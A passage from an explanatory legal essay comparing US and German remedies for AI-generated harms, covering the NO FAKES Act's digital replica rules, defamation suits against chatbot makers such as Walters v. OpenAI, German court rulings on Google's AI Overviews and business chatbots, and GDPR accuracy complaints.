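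**Licensing.** The right would be property, but people could not transfer it while alive, and creditors could not seize it in a bankruptcy. People could license it, even exclusively. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years. It would have to be in writing, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A child's licence would need court approval, last no more than five years and end at 18. Licences under a collective bargaining agreement covering digital replicas would be exempt from these limits.

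After a person dies, their heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed authorised public use in the two years before each renewal. The committee added that keeping a recognisable recording or film on sale is enough, which makes this test easy to meet. The right would also apply to people who died before the Act, so Elvis Presley's estate could register soon after the law took effect and, with renewals, keep the right until August 2047.

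The person shown could sue, as could a parent if that person is a child, an heir or a licensee. A company could also sue if it had an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. Each would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation, or should have discovered it.

**Takedown.** After a valid notice, an online service would have to remove a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific piece of material, so victims would not have to report each identical copy. Without first filing a lawsuit, victims could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the service to identify the uploader.

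A court could issue an injunction and award either a fixed sum or the claimant's actual losses plus the violator's profits, whichever was greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 per work for a company. An online service that had not made a good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. A winning claimant would also recover reasonable legal fees.

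The bill exempts genuine news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless they falsely suggest that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence, which avoids the Danish draft's uncertainty over labelling.

The committee also added a defence that partly restores the distinction between famous and unknown people. Nobody would be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who has no public recognition, or whose likeness has no commercial value. A studio that generated a fictional character could use this defence if the character happened to look like an unknown schoolteacher, but probably not if it looked like a film star.

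The bill would leave most existing state law in force. It would displace some newer state claims over replicas in expressive works but preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including those under the ELVIS Act and New York's Civil Rights Law. Its text also classifies it as an intellectual property law so that it falls within an exception to platform immunity.

The bill has not become law. On 30 September 2026 one of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, even though he had supported the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill could still pass by an ordinary vote.

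### Who would benefit?

Supporters argue that everyone needs the right. In a statement published by Senator Blackburn's office, Senator Chris Coons said that nobody should have to worry about a stolen voice or likeness, "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Gaps in state law support this argument, since an eighth grader may live in a state that protects only valuable identities or covers only commercial misuse. Older privacy claims only partly fill these gaps. False light, for example, applies only to portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, so the Copyright Office concluded that it would be less useful against replicas that are merely untrue, as Jenner & Block explain.

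Critics reply that a right given to everyone can still mainly benefit the businesses that license it. An eighth grader is unlikely to be offered a license deal for a digital replica, while a young singer may have to accept one to get a recording contract. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, a commentary on the 2024 version of the bill, warned that the bill's licensing terms were too broad and could cause people to lose control of their own voice and likeness.

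The 2026 text still gives reasons for this concern. A performer can grant an exclusive licence for ten years, and the bill does not prevent the parties from signing another one afterwards. A replica made under a licence can also stay in use on the same terms after the licence ends. A singer who regretted the deal therefore could not withdraw the recordings, whereas the Danish bill would let people withdraw consent for future publication.

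The supporters' best answer is that the bill is stricter than much of existing law. Tennessee lets people sign away the right permanently. The federal bill bans transfers during a person's lifetime, which would prevent a company from taking over someone's digital likeness in the way that worried Oetken. But because the bill preserves older state claims, a performer could apparently still sign away the Tennessee right. The licensing limits make the federal right safer to hold, but performers would still face pressure to license it.

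The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects for a different reason. It argues that the takedown system would lead services to remove lawful speech, because deleting a video is cheaper than deciding whether it is parody. It also objects to automatic filters and to subpoenas that could expose anonymous critics. Cruz raised related concerns when he blocked the bill, asking whether it might cover the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion.

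Supporters point to the bill's safeguards, including a counter-notice process that Representative Salazar's office describes as a way to protect free speech. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or sends one without considering the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. Services would have to remove matching copies but would have no other duty to monitor what users post.

These safeguards would deter some abuse, but the incentives still favour removal. A service that deletes a lawful parody owes nothing under the bill, while one that wrongly leaves up a replica could owe $25,000 or more. The bill reduces this risk for a service that reasonably believes the material is not a digital replica. Whether a realistic replica is protected satire is harder to judge, and the bill does not clearly reduce the risk for a service that mistakenly believes it is.

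To file a counter-notice, the uploader must provide an address and a signature witnessed in person by a notary, and the service can still choose not to restore the material. An anonymous satirist might prefer to leave the video offline. Fingerprints are also a problem, because the same clip could be unlawful in a fake advert and lawful in a news report about that advert.

### Case A under the two traditions

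Under a European personality right, it would not matter that the person shown in case A's fake sexual video is not famous or that the maker earned nothing from it. In Germany, the victim could ask a court to prohibit further publication and, because the intrusion is serious, to award compensation.

A traditional right of publicity fits the case badly. If the maker posted the video for free to humiliate the victim, the posting would probably not count as use for advertising or trade under New York's Civil Rights Law. The victim would have a better claim against a website that sold access to the video, but damages based on a licence fee might still be very small.

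The NO FAKES Act would give the victim much of what a personality right provides, although it classifies the right as property. The victim would not need to show commercial use or financial loss. The maker would owe at least $5,000 plus reasonable legal fees, and could not use parody or an "AI-generated" label as a defense. If the maker was anonymous, the victim could subpoena the website for a name, although the website might not have one. The website would generally be liable only if it failed to act on a valid notice.

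The tool's developer would be harder to hold liable. The bill covers tools designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". An app that makes nude images of anyone whose photograph a user uploads is not aimed at a particular person, so its developer could argue that the bill does not apply to it.

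## Can a chatbot's maker be sued for defamation in the United States?

Defamation law protects reputation, so it fits case B, in which the chatbot invented a fraud lawsuit, much better than copyright or likeness rights do. People and companies have been suing AI developers for defamation in US courts since 2023. The developer won the first of these cases that a court decided on the evidence, but largely because of facts that may not apply to other claimants.

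### What the claimant must prove

States word the elements of defamation differently, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) lists four: a false statement of fact about the claimant, publication to someone other than the claimant, fault by the defendant, and harm to the claimant's reputation.

Falsity is often easy to show, because developers rarely defend an invented accusation as true. Falsity is harder to show when an AI summary distorts a real document. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two suits by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had accused Grybniak of selling unregistered crypto tokens and misleading investors. A court ruled against him on registration but not on fraud, and he settled without admitting the accusations. He alleges that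 both companies' AI tools showed users statements that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. It would have been accurate to say only that the SEC had accused him, so his claims may depend on the exact wording about the court.

AI can also build a false statement out of true ones. Microsoft's Bing used the word "however" to join the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, as if they described one person. The educator sued, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it may never produce a public ruling.

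Defamation law has always covered letters and telephone calls to one person, The Volokh Conspiracy points out, so a chatbot's answer to one user should count as publication unless only the claimant saw it. A user who repeats the accusation elsewhere can also be liable, and the saved chat may show what that user had reason to doubt. It remains unsettled whether platform immunity protects a company from claims over text that its own AI generated.

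### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

A claimant suing a newspaper can ask what the reporter knew and what the editor checked, but a chatbot's output has no reporter or editor. The model generates text by predicting the next word from patterns in its training data, and it may fill a gap with an invented fact. Nobody at the developer sees the sentence before the user does, so the claimant has to look for fault in the system's design or in how the company responded to complaints.

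The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person or company usually has to prove negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term is a misleading name for publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The Supreme Court created this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Some people count as public figures only on the subjects they campaign about.

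| Claimant and subject | Fault required | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure | Actual malice | Proven losses, plus presumed or punitive damages where state law allows |
| Private claimant, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Proven losses; presumed and punitive damages require actual malice |
| Private claimant, private matter | Negligence in almost all states | Proven losses, and sometimes presumed damages without actual malice |

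The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that the legal question of actual malice concerns the company that makes the chatbot. The company's employees can know that the chatbot is spreading a particular falsehood, so actual malice may be possible to prove even though a language model has no obvious equivalent of a guilty mind.

The rule is unlikely to change soon. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Alan Dershowitz's challenge to it in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, but the Court takes a case only if four justices vote to hear it, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*.

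### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after repeated attempts by Riehl it produced a summary that described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer and stated that the lawsuit accused him of embezzlement.

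The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl was on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. He established within about 90 minutes that the summary was wrong.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. She gave three independent grounds.

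Cason's first reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning in its context. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably take the statement as describing actual facts, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's terms of use included a warning about inaccurate answers. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he did not believe the accusation.

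According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters had argued that users expect facts from ChatGPT because OpenAI offers it as a research tool. He argued that a jury should therefore decide how users would read the answer.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was itself negligent. Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. She also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and had not shown actual malice.

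The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under questioning that the answer had not harmed him, which defeated the presumption of harm that a false accusation of a crime normally creates. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

A claimant who could show that a reader believed the answer, present an expert witness and document lost sales would differ from Walters on all three grounds. The ruling also comes from one trial court, so courts in other states are free to disagree with it.

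### Can a warning defeat the claim?

Nearly every chatbot comes with a notice that it can make mistakes. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, "this litigation genre is moot". A developer could then avoid defamation claims by adding a brief disclaimer, whatever its system told people.

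A later court could read Cason's order as treating the general disclaimer as one factor among several, because she also relied on a specific message that ChatGPT could not read the document and on the reader's ability to check the answer against the original. Under that reading, a claim could still succeed in case B, where a customer asks whether a company is reliable, has nothing to compare the answer with, and sees no sign that this particular answer is doubtful.

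A statement can also do damage when readers doubt it. Suppose the customer thinks there is only a 30% chance that the fraud lawsuit exists. That may be enough to lose the sale if another company offers the same service at a similar price. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. His collection of posts, Reason's *Large Libel Models*, also quotes a warning that hallucinations may become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust the models. Someone who has found the last hundred answers correct has less reason to heed a permanent disclaimer.

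The best argument for giving warnings some weight is that an unreliable answer can still be useful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* describes AI output as a first attempt at research, which the user can then check. Specific warnings make checking easier. A user who is warned that the system could not open a source knows what to verify, whereas a general notice applies equally to correct and false answers.

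Lawyers on the *Law, disrupted* episode *Defamation and AI* thought Cason's reasoning on warnings might be vulnerable on appeal. A German court has already rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources themselves, the journalist Richard Connor reports.

### The two Starbuck lawsuits

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that Meta had failed to correct this after repeated notice. They settled in August without a court ruling on his claim. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

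His suit against Google went further, and on 24 July Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss it (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The 22 statements that Starbuck is suing over include false accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. They date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged its Bard chatbot into Gemini, although news reports described the case as being about Bard.

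As in the voice actors' case against Lovo, the judge had to assume at this stage that the claimant's account was true. In Delaware, a claim can proceed if success is conceivable, a lower standard than the "plausibility" that federal courts require. The lower standard made a large difference. For example, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had said it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams accepted the allegation for now because the AI's statement might have been true. Without Google's own records, that statement would be poor evidence at trial, since a chatbot can invent facts about its users as easily as facts about Starbuck.

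He also described two people who had approached him about what Google's AI had told them, and Adams held that he did not yet have to name them. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so part of the reasoning that helped OpenAI in Georgia does not apply there.

The notices matter most to the claim of actual malice. Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had corresponded with him about the problem. He then sent letters to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which its legal department received. All 22 statements came after these letters. Adams had not seen the letters, but reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice, and showing that the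 legal department received a letter may not be enough.

Adams put off ruling on the disclaimers because she had no evidence of which warnings users saw. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. She did not decide who caused the statements either. Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce them (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). If the evidence shows that only he received them, the claim will fail for lack of publication.

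### Wolf River and the newer cases

*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the lawsuit brought by the Minnesota solar installer Wolf River Electric, avoids several of these weaknesses. Google showed the false statements to ordinary people searching for the company. The complaint alleges that Google's search box even suggested adding the word "lawsuit" to the company's name. Different searches produced different versions of the story. One dated the attorney general's lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third associated the company with settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers.

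These answers cited news articles and an official publication, which could make them more convincing than an unsupported reply from a chatbot. The company also says it can identify customers who left because of the answers. In June 2025 it estimated its total losses at $110 million to $210 million, but it will have to show how much of that came from the invented lawsuit, because the same answers mentioned customer complaints on review sites. The January 2026 ruling only returned the case to state court, so no judge has yet decided whether Google was negligent or what effect its warnings had.

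Volokh counted Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States. In mid-November 2026, the Starbuck decision was the newest ruling on his list. A class action against xAI tests whether defamation extends to images. The woman who brought it in January 2026 alleges that xAI's Grok chatbot turned her photographs into sexualised deepfakes and so falsely implied that she had posed for them. The same theory might help the person in case A, but a visible "AI-generated" label would weaken it by removing the false impression.

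### Negligent design or an ignored notice

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) considers two main ways existing fault rules could apply to AI developers, one based on notice and the other on design.

He calls the first notice and blocking. A developer is very unlikely to know in advance that its system will defame a particular person, but it does know once that person reports a specific false statement. If it then makes no reasonable effort to block the statement, a court could find that it is knowingly publishing a falsehood. Quinn Emanuel object that courts normally measure fault at the time of publication. That rule protects the developer for answers its system gave before the notice, but each later answer is arguably a new publication.

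The second route is negligent design. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares it to a design-defect claim in product liability. The claimant would identify a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used. Volokh's example is code that checks quotations and blocks any the model made up.

Suppose the chatbot in case B tells 40 of the company's potential customers about the invented fraud lawsuit in March. The company complains on 1 April, and the chatbot tells another ten in May. Under notice and blocking, the company could claim only for business it lost from those last ten. It would have a fairly strong case, because the developer could have searched court records and found no lawsuit.

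A negligent design claim could cover all 50, but the company would have to prove much more. It might argue that the developer should have checked every claim about a lawsuit against a source before displaying it. An expert would need to explain whether such a check was feasible in March, how many false claims it would have caught and how many true ones it would have blocked. Walters lost partly because he offered no such evidence. For a small company with a few thousand dollars in lost sales, the expert might cost more than the claim is worth.

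Both routes have problems. Notice works well when the developer can easily check the facts, as in case B. Grybniak says he told Google and X about their errors, but to check his complaint, someone would have had to read a court ruling and a settlement and understand how they differ. A cautious developer might block all answers about him, including accurate ones about his settlement with the SEC. Volokh acknowledges that negligent design claims may require judges and juries without technical training to decide which designs are feasible. Goldman adds that a court looking to industry practice may favour the largest developers, who set a standard that smaller rivals may be unable to afford.

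Even so, both routes address Cason's objection to strict liability, because the claimant has to identify something the developer should have done differently, beyond merely releasing a system that makes mistakes.

### What a winning claimant can get

An individual can claim compensation for emotional distress as well as for lost business and reputation. Under Tennessee law, emotional distress was enough for Starbuck's suit to survive without proof of financial loss.

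Presumed damages would help a company that knows its reputation has suffered but cannot identify the customers it lost, though such damages may be hard to get. The court in Cason treated a publicly filed lawsuit as a matter of public concern, and another court might treat the fictional lawsuit in case B the same way. The company would then have to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages, even though it is a private claimant. It could do so by showing that the developer ignored its complaint, so a prompt and specific complaint is useful even if the developer does nothing.

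The company also wants the false statement to stop. US courts seldom order this before a final ruling, because the First Amendment creates a strong presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order shutting down a newspaper that had published scandalous accusations against officials. An early order could suppress a statement that later proves to be true, so courts usually let the speech continue and award damages afterwards if it was defamatory.

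Some courts will forbid a defendant to repeat specific statements found defamatory at trial. California's Supreme Court held that judges may do this in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007). Courts in other states are more reluctant to restrict future speech.

For case B this could mean a long wait, since Walters's lawsuit took almost two years to reach a trial court decision. Even a final order would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a newspaper's website, because there may be no stored article to delete. The model can repeat the accusation in different words, so an effective order would have to require the developer to block the accusation in any wording without also blocking true statements about the company.

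## What happens when one false AI answer is judged under different laws?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, five German courts ruled on claims seeking to stop AI-generated answers. Three cases concerned the AI summaries in Google's search engine, and two concerned chatbots. The claimants relied on personality rights, competition law, unfair competition law and trade mark law, and none asked for damages. The rulings come close to an experiment in which the legal category changes while the technology stays much the same, although the facts and judges also changed.

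### Direct and indirect liability

Mark Walters lost his American lawsuit partly because he could not show that OpenAI had been at fault. A German claimant must show fault to get damages but not to get an injunction. Under section 1004 of the Civil Code, which courts extend from property to reputation, the victim can demand that an "interferer" stop.

A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation. An indirect interferer contributes to somebody else's violation and is liable only if it neglected a reasonable duty to check. Search engines have traditionally counted as indirect interferers. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not make sensible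 use of the internet without search engines, and that operators cannot investigate pages written by strangers.

If a blogger had invented the fraud lawsuit in case B, the company could sue the blogger, but it could make Google remove the link only if its notice to Google made the falsehood obvious. If Google's own AI invented the lawsuit, there is no blogger to sue, and the company's legal position depends on whether a court treats the answer as Google's own statement.

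### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for a scam. Google suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name into the search box. Google's summary, called an AI Overview, began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond with two other firms, accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and gave advice on resisting unjustified bills. A search six days later produced a different text, which described invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both texts cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

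The publishers' lawyer complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held that Google was a direct interferer because the AI overviews were Google's own content (LG München I, 2026).

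- The overviews did more than list search results. They answered the question, arranged the material under new headings and gave advice. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- The overviews made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the two other firms or reported that they kept changing their names. The court gave this reason the most weight.
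- Any other answer would leave a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false statements. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a falsehood that took some investigation to disprove.

The argument about missing sources is the most convincing of these, but it also limits the ruling's reach. If Google accurately summarised somebody else's false article, the victim could sue the article's author, and only the argument about wording and structure would still support holding Google responsible.

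Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German law already protects when a headline makes sense on its own. The overviews contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it against every link.

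The court also rejected Google's reliance on the 2018 precedent. It reasoned that AI summaries are convenient but not essential, since people can find what they need from links, and that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. Because the publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google had to make this comparison only after a complaint. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the summary was.

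Google had to provide evidence for the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. It pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court held that complaints from unknown users did not establish the facts. The phrase about dubious business practices counted as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion depended on the invented connection with the two other firms. The court also gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing the opinion, because an algorithm had produced it and no person actually held it.

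The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this statement. That is hard to follow, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a "known scheme" for doing exactly that.

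Google may no longer make eight statements about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for Google's managers. The overviews had changed by the time of the ruling, but Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty, and its algorithms might produce the old claims again. German injunctions generally cover statements that are the same in substance, so a paraphrase would not necessarily avoid the ban. Google also had to pay 80% of the court costs. It said it would appeal, according to DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The ruling was therefore not final, but the publishers could enforce it in the meantime.

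### Two chatbot cases

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on X. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the remark that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the statement on 23 September without a hearing. As in Munich, the court relied on the personality right, which German courts extend to companies and associations. According to LG Hamburg (2025), xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the account. The court expected users to give them particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. xAI had to show that the statement was true but submitted nothing to show this. The reasons take up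 only nine short paragraphs, so the order is weaker evidence than the Munich judgment of how a court would decide a fully contested case.

The second chatbot belonged to a beauty clinic called Aesthetify, whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". In April 2025 a user asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. In reply to further questions, the chatbot said they held two specialist titles that do not exist.

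The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading business conduct. It had to show that the answers could deceive the average consumer and influence a decision such as booking a treatment, but it did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot or lost money.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the clinic's website, on which it was trained, was correct. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm (OLG Hamm) held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. It compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which the Federal Court of Justice had treated as the provider's own activity in 2021. Indirect liability did not help the clinic. German courts no longer use it in unfair competition law, and the chatbot was not a third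 party whose conduct the clinic might have only a limited duty to check.

The court added that the clinic would also have lost under a test of reasonable care, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and the clinic could have prevented the problem before launch. After the association complained, the clinic quickly fixed it with an instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the German word for a specialist. The judges did not decide whether a user who provokes a false answer with a leading question should be treated differently.

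The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. It prohibited the three false descriptions and ordered the clinic to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

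### Two failed claims against Google

Plastic surgeons applied to the Frankfurt Regional Court in July 2025 over an AI overview of penis enlargement. It wrongly stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. Surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold that part in place. The overview did not name the surgeons, so a personality rights claim would have been difficult. They relied instead on section 19 of Germany's competition act, which forbids dominant companies from unfairly obstructing other businesses.

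The court accepted that Google dominates the search market and that its overviews probably reduce visits to other websites. The judges thought it "entirely possible" that a false overview could be an unfair obstruction, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. They rejected the application on 10 September because later lines of the overview explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so the text as a whole was not false.

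The Berlin case concerned "perfume twins", cheap imitations of well-known scents. When users asked for imitations of a particular brand, Google's overviews and its chatbot-like AI Mode named some and linked to their sellers. A company in the perfume group applied for an injunction, arguing that Google was using the company's trade marks to advertise the imitations.

Berlin's Regional Court II rejected the application on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment (LG Berlin II, 2026). A company infringes an EU trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The court held that Google did neither. It described the AI functions as merely a new format for search results, and thought a reasonably attentive user would recognise their output as a summary of other people's content. That output depended on what others had published.

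The unfair competition claim failed for lack of standing, because only a competitor could bring it and a perfume seller does not compete with a search engine. Google might have counted as a competitor if it had deliberately promoted the imitators' sales, but it received no payment for the links in the summaries. The perfume company expressly chose not to argue that Google failed to act after a complaint, so the court did not consider liability on that ground.

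### Category, facts or court?

| Court | Claimant | Legal basis | Main points to establish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Campaign group | Personality right | A damaging factual claim about the group; xAI had to show it was true | Injunction |
| Frankfurt | Surgeons | Competition law | Market dominance and a false statement that obstructed their business | Rejected |
| Hamm | Consumer association | Unfair competition law | Misleading conduct that could influence customers | Injunction and €260 |
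| Munich | Two publishers | Personality right | Damaging claims about them; Google had to show that the most serious factual ones were true | Injunction against most statements |
| Berlin | Perfume company | Trade mark and unfair competition law | Google's own commercial use of the marks, or competition between the parties | Rejected |

The Frankfurt court accepted most of the surgeons' legal theory but ruled against them on the facts. They might have won if the overview had been plainly false.

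The Berlin result depended more on the legal category. Under trade mark law, the perfume company had to show how Google was using its brands, and the accuracy of the summaries was not the issue. The Munich publishers would probably have lost a trade mark claim as well, because a warning against a shop does not advertise Google's services. The perfume company would have struggled to bring a claim based on a personality right, since the answers contained no invented scandal about it.

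The legal category also affected where an order could apply. The Berlin court could have banned infringements only in Germany, because the plaintiff had sued where the infringement took place and not in Ireland, where the defendant, a Google company, is based. The Munich court refused to limit its injunction to Germany.

The Frankfurt court treated the same AI overview differently under two laws. The surgeons also argued that Google was favouring its own service in breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act. For that claim, the court classified overviews as search results, so there was no separate service to favour. Under German competition law, however, it refused to let Google treat the overview as merely other people's information.

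Some of the difference does come from the courts. Courts in Munich and Berlin both asked whether an ordinary user would regard the summary as Google's own statement, and gave opposite answers. They also disagreed about control, with the Munich judges emphasising that Google runs the algorithms and the Berlin judges that outside websites supply the information.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as reaching the same conclusion under different statutes, but he does not include Berlin. Grünecker find the Berlin approach more realistic, because AI summaries depend on outside sources and a search company that is liable for every answer might suppress too much. That concern is reasonable for a summary that repeats its sources accurately, but it is a weaker defence of the Munich overviews, because no outside source had made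 the claims about the two other firms.

If the Berlin judges had applied their view of AI summaries to the publishers' case, they would probably have treated Google as an indirect interferer. The publishers would then have needed to show that their complaint revealed an obvious violation. Google argued that the complaint did not, because Google could not tell whether the publishers had links to the other firms. The choice of court could therefore have changed the result even under the same legal category. In the Hamm appeal, the Federal Court of Justice may settle when a company is responsible for a chatbot on its own website, but it could decide the case without ruling on search summaries.

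### Data protection as a remedy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, which doesn't depend on harm to reputation. Article 5 requires organisations that process personal data to keep them accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay. They can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can order a correction or impose a fine.

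Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. It argued that a general warning about mistakes does not remove the duty of accuracy.

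Holmen's case would be difficult under American defamation law if nobody else had seen the answer, because defamation requires publication to a third party. The GDPR has no such requirement, and a false statement about an identifiable person still counts as personal data. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

Correction is technically difficult because a language model has no entry for Holmen that OpenAI could edit. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the murder story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. Regulators have disagreed about whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store any, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that each model has to be assessed individually. If Hamburg is right,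 Holmen can demand accurate answers but not a change to the model itself.

Holmen could also sue for compensation under Article 82. He would have to prove harm, but distress can qualify, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that it does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

### Case B in Germany

The company in case B could not use any of these data protection rights. The Munich court pointed out that the GDPR protects natural persons and that the publishers were companies. The table compares the company's options with those a private person would have if a chatbot invented the same fraud lawsuit about them.

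| Route | Company | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Personality right: injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Personality right: money for humiliation | Generally no | Yes, in serious cases |
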